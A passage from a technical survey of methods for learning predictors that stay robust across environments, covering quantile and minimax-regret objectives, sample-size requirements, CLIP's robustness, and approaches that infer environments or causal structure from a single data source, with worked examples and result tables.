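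The general guarantee from Eastwood and colleagues allows for two errors. With enough cases in each environment, the estimated quantile is close to a true quantile of the risk for every predictor at once. That true quantile may be at a slightly lower level than the one requested, by an amount that shrinks as the number of environments grows. Both errors matter in practice. With five training hospitals, an estimate of the 99% quantile depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the tail. They accept that $\eta$ then has a less precise meaning, although it still controls how cautious the predictor is.

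The method was tested on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs of 182 animal species. Each camera is an environment, with 243 cameras for training and 48 for testing. The table shows the test loss across cameras.

| Method | Mean | Median | 90% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| IRM | 1.53 | 1.24 | 2.36 | 7.46 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
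| Quantile, $\eta = 0.5$ | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| Quantile, $\eta = 0.1$ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, $\eta = 0.01$ | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

The setting $\eta = 0.1$ has the lowest 90% quantile and $\eta = 0.01$ the lowest worst case, as intended. But both also have a lower mean than ordinary training, which is supposed to minimise the mean. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or that the test cameras are harder than the training ones. If the test cameras are harder, the training and test cameras do not come from one population, and the theory does not apply.

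A second dataset, for predicting the biological activity of molecules, has 44,930 training environments and 43,793 test environments. Ordinary training had the lowest mean loss, 0.051 against 0.053 for the quantile method at $\eta = 0.01$. The quantile method reduced the loss in the worst environment from 16.04 to 7.16, but reduced the 99% quantile only from 0.49 to 0.46. The worst-environment loss comes from a single environment, and environments average fewer than four molecules each, so it may reflect one or two badly predicted molecules.

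### Minimax regret

A quantile still ranks environments by their risk, so the ones that shape the predictor may be the ones with the noisiest outcomes, as with group DRO. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, compare each group with what is achievable there. For $K$ groups, they solve

$$\min_f \max_{1 \le k \le K} \Big[ R_k(f) - \min_g R_k(g) \Big].$$

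The difference in brackets is the *regret* in group $k$, and $g$ ranges over the same class of predictors as $f$.

Suppose a single input has variance 1 in both groups. The best slope is 0 in group A, where the noise variance is 1, and 2 in group B, where it is 9. A slope $b$ has risk $b^2 + 1$ in A and $(b-2)^2 + 9$ in B. Group DRO gives a slope of 2, with risks of 5 in A and 9 in B, because B has the larger risk for every slope from 0 to 2. Minimax regret gives a slope of 1, which lowers the risk in A to 2 and raises it in B to 10, for a regret of 1 in each group.

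Least squares on equal numbers from each group would also give the slope 1, but if 90% of the patients came from group A it would give 0.2. The minimax-regret solution doesn't depend on these proportions. In linear regression with the same input covariance in every group, the minimax-regret coefficients are the centre of the smallest ball that contains every group's best coefficients, with distances measured using that covariance.

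Mo and colleagues also discuss the *maximin effect*, an earlier method that maximises the smallest reduction in error in any group, relative to predicting zero. In the example it chooses a slope of 0, because the input has no predictive value in group A. The choice between minimax regret and group DRO depends on whether the analyst cares about the total error or only the part that a model could remove. A patient at a noisy hospital is affected by the total error, and minimax regret has a higher worst-case risk than group DRO.

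For the observed groups and all mixtures of them, the fitted predictor's worst-case regret exceeds the minimum by an amount that typically shrinks as

$$\sqrt{\frac{C + \log K}{n_{\min}}},$$

where $C$ measures the complexity of the class and $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group. Mo and colleagues then treat the groups as random draws from a larger population and bound the regret in the worst group of that whole population. This adds a term of order $(C \log (K/C)/K)^{1/\nu}$. The exponent $\nu$ describes how rare near-worst groups are, and a larger $\nu$ means that they are rarer.

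This is a more ambitious guarantee than protecting all but a fraction of groups, and it can require far more groups. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the extra term takes twice as many groups if $\nu = 1$ and 32 times as many if $\nu = 5$. The theorem assumes that the probability of landing near the worst case is not too small, so it gives no useful guarantee for a population with a few isolated, very unusual hospitals.

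### Samples within each environment

The number of environments and the number of cases in each matter for different reasons. Suppose we have one patient from each of a million hospitals. One classifier errs on 30% of patients at every hospital, and another errs on every patient at 30% of hospitals and on none at the others. Both misclassify each patient in this sample independently with probability 0.3, so we can't tell them apart. The sample gives a good estimate of the average error but not of the fraction of hospitals with a high error rate. With two patients from each hospital, we can tell them apart, because the first classifier gets both patients wrong at 9% of hospitals and the second at 30%.

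Dwork and colleagues' procedure needs every classifier's error in every training environment to within some accuracy $\epsilon$. For this, a number of cases per environment of order

$$\frac{v + \log(n/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

is enough. More environments slightly increase this requirement, because the analyst has more error rates to estimate and any one of them could mislead. The bound of Mo and colleagues depends on the smallest group in the same way.

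Estimating regret takes still more data, because the analyst also has to estimate the best achievable risk in each group. With noise variance $\sigma^2$, $p$ coefficients and $n_k$ patients, a group's own least-squares fit has an average training error of $\sigma^2(1 - p/n_k)$, so even the best predictor appears to have a regret of $\sigma^2 p/n_k$. With a noise variance of 9, ten coefficients and 30 patients, the estimated regret is 3, although the true value is 0. If a group has fewer patients than coefficients, its own model fits the training data exactly, so the estimated regret equals the whole training risk and the objective for that group is the same as in group DRO.

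*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026), a preprint without experiments, proposes a minimum number of cases per environment that falls as the number of environments, $E$, rises. With Zheng's illustrative constants and a tolerance of 0.1, the minimum is $921/E + 50$. That is 142 cases in each of 10 environments or 59 in each of 100, and it never falls below 50.

The tolerance refers to the gap between the pooled classifier's training error and that of the best classifier for each environment. Zheng's derivation of the rule starts from an upper bound on this gap but drops a positive term. With 10 environments, the bound is 0.15 at 142 cases per environment, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 275 cases per environment.

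More seriously, the proof wrongly assumes that the pooled classifier's average training error is no higher than the average when each environment uses the classifier fitted to its own data. The pooled error is never lower and can be much higher. Suppose a positive test means sepsis at half the hospitals and no sepsis at the other half. Each hospital's own classifier can be perfect, but any single classifier is wrong for half of the patients on average. Adding patients and hospitals leaves that gap at 0.5, even though the bound goes to zero. The rule therefore has no valid proof for environments whose best classifiers differ, and is not a sound basis for deciding how many records to collect.

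### Few different environments or many similar ones

Zheng also describes two related results that assume plenty of data in every environment. Wang and colleagues (2024) derived a lower bound on the minimax risk that shows the value of more training environments. Zheng and Teng (2026) argued that more environments help mainly because they bring larger differences, and that a few can be enough if they differ sufficiently. They measure difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which requires the environments to overlap in the cases they can produce.

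In the one-input example, the analyst can estimate the causal slope from two hospitals where $X$ has different variances. If everything is normally distributed, a standard error of 0.05 requires about 1,400 patients from each hospital when the variances are 2 and 4, but about 104,000 from each when they are 2 and 2.2. In this model, a third hospital identical to the second helps only by adding more patients.

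In this setting, training domains differ usefully when their inputs shift in the directions that matter while the causal function and the confounding stay the same. Two hospitals whose patients differ in severity of illness can also have a large Kullback–Leibler divergence, but in the earlier example that difference led the analyst to the wrong slope. The analyst therefore needs to know what changed between domains, not just how large the divergence is.

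### Covering a test environment or generalising to it

Varied training data may help simply by including the kind of environment that the predictor meets later. If hospitals are sampled at random, a kind that makes up 2% of the population is missing from a sample of 39 with probability 45%, and the analyst needs 149 hospitals to include at least one with 95% probability. Variation may also let a learner discard relations that change between environments, or measure a causal effect, and so predict well in environments unlike any in the training data. The two-hospital estimate above is an example of this second benefit, but applying it to larger shifts assumes linearity.

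Separating these effects in large models trained on web data takes deliberate experiments. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained to match images with captions using 400 million pairs collected from the internet. CLIP and a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, both scored 76.2% on ImageNet's own test. On ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same objects, CLIP scored 60.2% and the standard network 25.2%. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, the scores were 88.9% and 37.7%.

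In 2022, Fang and colleagues tested five explanations for this kind of robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, language supervision during training, the use of language at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains the model to tell matching image-text pairs from mismatched ones. To separate the effect of language from the effect of the choice of images, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images and trained on those pairs. They concluded that the more diverse training distribution was the main cause and the other four factors contributed little or nothing.

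Their conclusion fits both kinds of benefit, because a diverse web collection contains drawings and paintings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues first removed images from LAION, a public web dataset, until it was no more similar to the test sets than ImageNet was. CLIP models trained on the remaining images did worse on some tests, but their overall accuracy stayed high. High similarity to particular test images therefore does not fully explain CLIP's results.

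But removing the closest matches can leave many other drawings in the data. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues instead sorted LAION by style, creating one dataset of natural photographs and another of renditions. By training CLIP models on these datasets, they showed that a significant part of the original performance came from training examples in the test style. They called the apparent generalisation of web-trained models an illusion. They also mixed the two styles in varying proportions and found that the proportions affected how well a model did on both, as one would expect if coverage matters.

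"Illusion" is too strong if the goal is only a classifier that works on drawings, since including drawings in the training data is a good way to get one. But the word is the right warning against using CLIP's score on ImageNet-Sketch to predict its accuracy on a style of image that the web does not contain.

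## Attempts to learn robustness from a single data source

Many analysts have records from only one hospital, or one large file that doesn't show where each record came from. The estimators in earlier sections compare labelled environments, so they are of little use here. Several other methods are meant to work without environment labels.

The three models in the one-input example produce the same normal data with different causal slopes, so a single data source seems insufficient on its own for learning robustness. An analyst who also knows something else, such as the shape of the noise, may be able to reject some of the models. Every method below relies on extra knowledge of this kind.

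### Noise that is not normal

In the vasopressor example, the dose was $X := H + \varepsilon_X$ and the score was $Y := -0.5X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$, with normal noise throughout. Now suppose that $\varepsilon_X$ is skewed, because a few patients receive much more of the drug than the others for reasons unrelated to severity. Let it be an exponential variable with mean 1, minus 1, which keeps its variance at 1. Least squares still gives a slope of $+0.5$, because the variances and covariances have not changed. But multiplying the equation for $Y$ by $X^2$ and averaging gives

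$$\mathbb{E}[X^2Y] = -0.5\,\mathbb{E}[X^3] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[X^2H].$$

The last term is zero because $H$ is symmetric around zero and independent of $\varepsilon_X$. The analyst can estimate the other two averages, which are $-1$ and $2$, and their ratio is the causal slope of $-0.5$. The few very high doses act as a small experiment, much like a second hospital with a different dosing policy.

This works only if the skewness comes from the dosing. In a rival model, severity is the skewed variable, $\varepsilon_X$ is normal, the causal slope is 1.5 and each unit of severity *lowers* the score by 2 points. This model produces exactly the same distribution of doses and scores. A clinician would reject it because severe illness should not improve the score, but no one could rule it out from the records alone.

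*Identifiability of causal effects with non-Gaussianity and auxiliary covariates* (2023) proves that the effect of a single treatment is identifiable if the hidden confounder and an extra recorded covariate are normally distributed, the covariate is correlated with the treatment, and the treatment's own noise is not normal. The noise in the outcome can have any distribution. According to *Estimation of linear, non-gaussian causal models*, non-normal data identify the whole causal graph when the relations are linear and there are no hidden confounders. *Controlling for discrete unmeasured confounding in nonlinear causal models* (2024) allows nonlinear effects but assumes that the hidden confounder is discrete and that the analyst knows the causal order.

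An analyst who finds the causal slope this way can compute the minimax slope for any limit on the shifts in $X$, just as with two hospitals. Unlike training environments, though, the noise gives no information about which shifts to expect.

### Synthetic environments

Yang and colleagues try to replace both uses of environments, finding a stable predictor and choosing the shifts to guard against, with a single distribution. Their structural assumption is

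$$Y := g_0(X) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \text{ independent of } g_0(X),$$

where $g_0$ is the causal function and $\varepsilon$ has mean zero. The noise may still be correlated with inputs that $g_0$ ignores, so $X$ can include effects of $Y$ or inputs that share a hidden confounder with it. The assumption is much stricter when there is only one input. In the vasopressor example, anyone who knows the causal prediction $-0.5X$ also knows the dose, so the noise would have to be independent of the dose, and it is not.

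If the assumption holds, the causal function's average squared error is the same for patients with low predictions as for patients with high ones. To test whether a candidate $g$ has this property, Yang and colleagues build artificial hospitals by reweighting the patients according to $g(X)$, which changes the mix of patients but not the distribution of $Y$ given $X$. The causal function has the same risk in every hospital built from its own predictions.

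There are infinitely many ways to reweight, but Yang and colleagues prove that the simplest ones are enough. They keep only the patients with predictions up to a threshold $s$, and check that the risk among them equals the overall risk for every $s$. With $R = (Y - g(X))^2$, their penalty squares the gap at each threshold and averages over the distribution of the predictions:

$$\mathcal{T}(g) = \int \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\mathbf{1}\{g(X) \le s\}\big] - \mathbb{E}[R]\,P(g(X) \le s) \Big)^2 dP_g(s).$$

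This is a version of the Cramér–von Mises distance, which statisticians use to compare two distributions. The learner minimises $\mathbb{E}[R] + \lambda\,\mathcal{T}(g)$.

For example, suppose a predictor has an average squared error of 1 in the half of patients with the lowest predictions and 5 in the other half, so its risk is 3. At the midpoint, the gap is $0.5 - 3 \times 0.5 = -1$, and averaging the squared gap over all thresholds gives $\mathcal{T} = 1/3$.

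### The shifts that the penalty covers

Yang and colleagues prove that the penalised objective is also a kind of worst-case risk. It equals the maximum, over all smooth reweightings by predicted rank, of the reweighted risk minus a penalty for uneven weights. This penalty is proportional to $1/\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ guards against stronger reweighting.

In the example with $\lambda = 2$, the worst weights rise from 0 for the patient with the lowest prediction to 2 for the patient with the highest. Subtracting the penalty of 0.67 from the reweighted risk of 4.33 leaves 3.67, the same as $3 + 2 \times \tfrac13$. With $\lambda$ above 2, some weights become negative, so they no longer describe a real population and the objective is only an upper bound for populations that could exist.

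All these shifts are covariate shifts, which flexible least squares already handles without a penalty. The guarantee at finite $\lambda$ is therefore a weak reason to adopt the penalty. Protection against harder shifts, such as a change in how $Y$ affects one of the inputs, requires finding the causal function.

### Identifying the causal function

As $\lambda$ grows, the method approaches the lowest-risk predictor among those with zero penalty. The causal function is one of them, but there may be others with lower risk. Yang and colleagues exclude these with an *orthogonality condition*, which requires every predictor $g$ with zero penalty to satisfy $\mathbb{E}[g(X)\,\varepsilon] = 0$. The confounding term in the earlier risk decomposition is then zero for every such predictor, so none has lower risk than the causal function.

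Analysts can't test the orthogonality condition with one distribution, but Yang and colleagues provide a test of whether a predictor's error is constant across its predictions. Passing this test doesn't show that the predictor is causal.

Jointly normal data violate the condition whenever least squares differs from the causal function. The least-squares error for such data is independent of $X$, so its penalty is zero. Since least squares also has the lowest risk, it minimises the objective for every $\lambda$. In the one-input example, the method therefore returns the slope 1.5 under all three models. This slope is correct for the model without confounding, and the other two models break the structural assumption, so the new result doesn't contradict the earlier impossibility argument.

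### Simulations

In the first simulation, $X_1$ causes $Y$ through $Y = 2X_1 + \varepsilon_Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$ through $X_2 = 0.5Y + \varepsilon_{ch}$. Both noise terms have two peaks, so they are far from normal. Yang and colleagues fitted linear models to 2,000 cases and then changed only the equation for $X_2$. The table gives average squared errors over 20 runs.

| Equation for $X_2$ at test time | Least squares | Penalty, $\lambda = 10^6$ | Causal function |
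|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.86 | 4.01 | 4.01 |
| $-0.5Y + \varepsilon_{ch}$ | 9.17 | 4.03 | 4.01 |
| $Y + 3\varepsilon_{ch}$ | 8.93 | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| $-Y + \varepsilon_{ch}$ | 13.86 | 4.01 | 4.01 |

The penalty recovers the causal function almost exactly from one distribution, but this result depends on the two-peaked noise. With normal noise of the same variances, least squares would have nearly the same errors as in the table, and the method would give the least-squares solution for every value of $\lambda$.

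A nonlinear version with a small neural network was less successful. Across three similar shifts, the worst average error was 5.01 for least squares, 2.30 at the best setting ($\lambda = 5{,}000$) and about 1 for the causal function. The fitted function was closest to the causal one at $\lambda = 100$ and 500, but at 10,000 it was further away than the least-squares fit. Yang and colleagues have no rule for choosing $\lambda$ from data. They suspect that a very large $\lambda$ favours functions whose penalty happens to be small in the sample.

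They also added an anchor variable that shifts $X_2$ by up to 0.3 in training. The worst-case error was 13.85 for least squares, 12.68 for DRIG, 6.56 for anchor regression and 4.22 for the new penalty, which did not use the anchor. The comparison is somewhat unfair to anchor regression, because the largest $\gamma$ they tried was 100. The model's equations imply that, with unlimited data, its worst-case error is about 6.5 at $\gamma = 100$ and 4.3 at $\gamma = 1{,}000$, but with 2,000 cases sampling error would cancel some of that gain.

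### Gene-knockdown data

Yang and colleagues also used a Perturb-seq experiment on human RPE1 cells, but with different genes and test conditions from Kostin and colleagues' test. They trained linear models to predict the activity of the gene EIF1 from nine other genes, using 11,485 undisturbed cells and 1,865 cells from ten knockdowns. The 50 test environments were knockdowns of genes outside this group of ten.

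With all the training data, DRIG combined with the new penalty, computed separately in each environment, had the lowest median error (0.317) and the lowest worst-case error (0.681). A further experiment varied the number of knockdowns in training, keeping about 5,000 cells each time. The table gives the average worst-case error over 20 random draws.

| Knockdowns in training | Least squares | Anchor regression | DRIG | New penalty | New penalty with DRIG |
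|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | – | – | 0.741 | – |
| 1 | 1.113 | 1.042 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 2 | 1.034 | 0.892 | 0.828 | 0.729 | 0.702 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.678 |
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.784 | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.671 |
| 7 | 0.887 | 0.776 | 0.662 | 0.729 | 0.645 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

The combination has the lowest error in every row that includes it. Without any knockdowns, the penalty alone reduces the worst-case error of least squares by about a third, which is strong evidence that a single distribution can contain useful information about robustness. But the penalty hardly improves as knockdowns are added, while DRIG improves greatly and overtakes it at five knockdowns. Varied data therefore contributed something that the penalty could not extract from undisturbed cells.

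The size of these gains is less certain. Yang and colleagues chose the 50 test environments because least squares on undisturbed cells did worst there, which favours any alternative to it. They also tuned every method on the test environments. With no knockdowns, the best $\lambda$ was at or near the top of the range in every draw, and an analyst without test data would not have known to go that high. From five knockdowns on, the combination's lead over DRIG is only 0.01 to 0.03, which is close to the sampling error. One of the ten knockdowns targets EIF1 itself, which their model doesn't allow.

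For linear predictors with $\gamma \ge 1$, the combined objective bounds both the DRIG worst-case risk and the cost-adjusted risk under reweighting. Yang and colleagues do not prove a bound for a new environment with both kinds of shift at once.

### Finding hidden environments in a pooled file

Sometimes a file contains data from several environments and only the environment labels are missing. Suppose an analyst knows that the pooled file in the one-input example comes from two hospitals and that the data in each are normally distributed. A mixture of two different normal distributions determines its components, so with enough records the analyst could recover both covariance matrices and compute the causal slope of 1 as before. If the data might not be normal, the same file could have come from a single hospital with unusual noise.

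Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, use a more general version of this idea. They assume that the inputs divide into invariant features, whose relation with $Y$ is the same in every environment, and variant features, whose relation with $Y$ can change arbitrarily. Their algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Fit several regressions of $Y$ on the variant features at once, and assign each case to a group according to which regression fits it best.
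2. Treat the groups as environments, and select the features for which the gradient of the loss is similar in all of them. The remaining features count as variant in the next round.

In the first round, all the features count as variant.

The grouping can also improve on labels that are too coarse. In one of their examples, the task is to tell cats from dogs in photographs that come in two labelled sets. In both sets, 90% of the cats are in water and 90% of the dogs are on grass, so the background looks like an invariant feature. Each set is a mixture of two sources with opposite backgrounds, and separating the sources shows that the background is unreliable.

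In a simulation with ten inputs, 95% of the 2,000 training cases came from one source and 5% from another. The largest error over ten test environments was 0.608 for least squares, 0.472 for IRM with the true labels and 0.465 for the new method. Stopping after one round gave 0.577, so the alternation helped. On three real tasks (car insurance, income and house prices), the method had the lowest error in 16 of 18 test environments. Liu and colleagues prove that if either step has the right answer, the other can reach it, but they don't prove that the algorithm gets there from its starting point. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) extends the method to features that a neural network computes.

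### Why the labels cannot come from the data alone

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that without further assumptions, no algorithm can learn from a pooled dataset which features are invariant. In their example of coloured digits, shape and colour both agree with the label in 63.75% of cases, only shape in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%.

Two different pairs of environments could produce these numbers. In the first, shape agrees with the label in 75% of cases in both environments, while colour agrees in 80% in one and 90% in the other. In the second, colour agrees in 85% of cases in both, while shape agrees in 80% in one and 70% in the other. An algorithm that has only the pooled data must give the same answer for both pairs, so it is wrong for at least one. Lin and colleagues prove that whenever the unstable features are related to the label in the pooled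 distribution, the same distribution could also have come from environments that require a different answer.

They trained neural networks on images for both histories. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) uses the mistakes of an ordinarily trained model to guess the environments. The table shows test accuracy in percent after the unstable feature's relation with the label reverses.

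| Method | Uses environment labels | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL does well on the first task because it assumes that an ordinary model relies on the unstable feature. When the stable feature is the stronger one, this assumption makes EIIL discard the stable feature instead. Lin and colleagues point out that heterogeneous risk minimisation depends on its own assumption that unstable features differ more between groups than causal features do.

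The ZIN method uses an additional recorded variable $Z$, such as the date or location. It searches for the division of the data by $Z$ that makes the current predictor look least stable, then trains against that division. Two conditions on $Z$ are sufficient for ZIN to identify the invariant features and, under some technical assumptions, also necessary. $Z$ must contain no further information about $Y$ once the invariant features are known, and every unstable feature's relation with $Y$ must change across some division of the data by $Z$. A direct cause or effect of $Y$ therefore can't serve as $Z$.

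An algorithm that assigns cases to environments freely, as EIIL does, breaks the first condition. It could put all the patients whom a sound blood test classifies correctly into one "hospital" and the rest into another. A positive result would then appear to indicate disease in the first hospital and health in the second.

In a simulation where an unstable feature weakened over time, ZIN with the date as $Z$ had a worst-case accuracy of 85.4%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training, 50.0% for heterogeneous risk minimisation and 85.5% for IRM with the true periods. A second test was to predict whether people in CelebA photographs are smiling, where gender was the source of a misleading correlation. Without the gender labels, ZIN had a worst-case accuracy of 47.6% with one recorded attribute as $Z$, the same as ordinary training, and 67.3% with seven. IRM with the gender labels reached 75.0%.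 ZIN therefore depends on having recorded variables related to the unstable feature.

### Data augmentation

Data augmentation, which can widen the support, also creates artificial variation. Christiansen and colleagues note that training on rotated, cropped or recoloured copies of photographs helps models generalise to unseen environments. The copies keep the original labels, so the analyst has to know that the alterations would not change them.

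Randomly recolouring the digits in Lin and colleagues' first history leaves shape as the only useful feature, and a classifier that used shape perfectly would be 75% accurate whatever the colours. In the second history, the same recolouring destroys colour, which is the stable feature. A classifier that relied on shape would then be about 10% accurate on the test images, because shape agrees with the label in only a tenth of them.

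With measured inputs, it is harder to know which alterations are safe. Suppose an analyst in the one-input example wants to protect against shifts with $\mathbb{E}[A^2] = 18$, and adds random amounts with variance 18 to each patient's dose while keeping the response. The altered copies are wrong because the extra doses would have changed the response. Least squares fitted to these copies gives a slope of $3/(2+18) = 0.15$, and its risk under a real shift of that size is 18.15, compared with 6 for ordinary least squares. The augmentation would be right if the added amounts were measurement error, the case in which ridge regression is minimax. For real changes in dose, the analyst would also have to add the causal slope times the added amount to the response, which requires knowing the slope.

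Repeated photographs of the same person can replace artificial copies. Yang and colleagues describe a method by Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen that groups images with the same person and label, and penalises differences between predictions within each group.

### Which shifts each approach covers

Heterogeneous risk minimisation and ZIN don't need environment labels, but they still need varied data. If the pooled data come from a single environment, there are no hidden groups to find. The other approaches can work with a single environment, but only under assumptions about the noise or about which alterations matter.

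| Approach | What replaces labelled environments | Shifts it covers | Shifts it can't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-normal noise | Knowing that the skewness or other non-normality comes from the input's own noise | Shifts of the inputs, of any size in a linear model | Changes in the hidden confounder or in the causal function |
| Synthetic environments, finite $\lambda$ | The spread of predictions within one distribution | Changes in the proportions of patients with high and low predictions | Changes in $Y$ given $X$ |
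| Synthetic environments, large $\lambda$ | Noise independent of the causal prediction, plus orthogonality | Also changes in how $Y$ affects other inputs | Changes in the equation for $Y$ |
| Heterogeneous risk minimisation | Hidden groups in which the unstable relations differ | Changes in relations that differ between the groups | Changes in relations that are the same in every group |
| ZIN | A recorded variable such as date or place | Changes in relations that vary with that variable | Changes in relations that do not vary with it |
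| Data augmentation | Knowing which alterations keep the label | The alterations used | All other changes |

Of these approaches, only augmentation adds inputs outside the training range, so with the others a nonlinear predictor still needs an extrapolation assumption.
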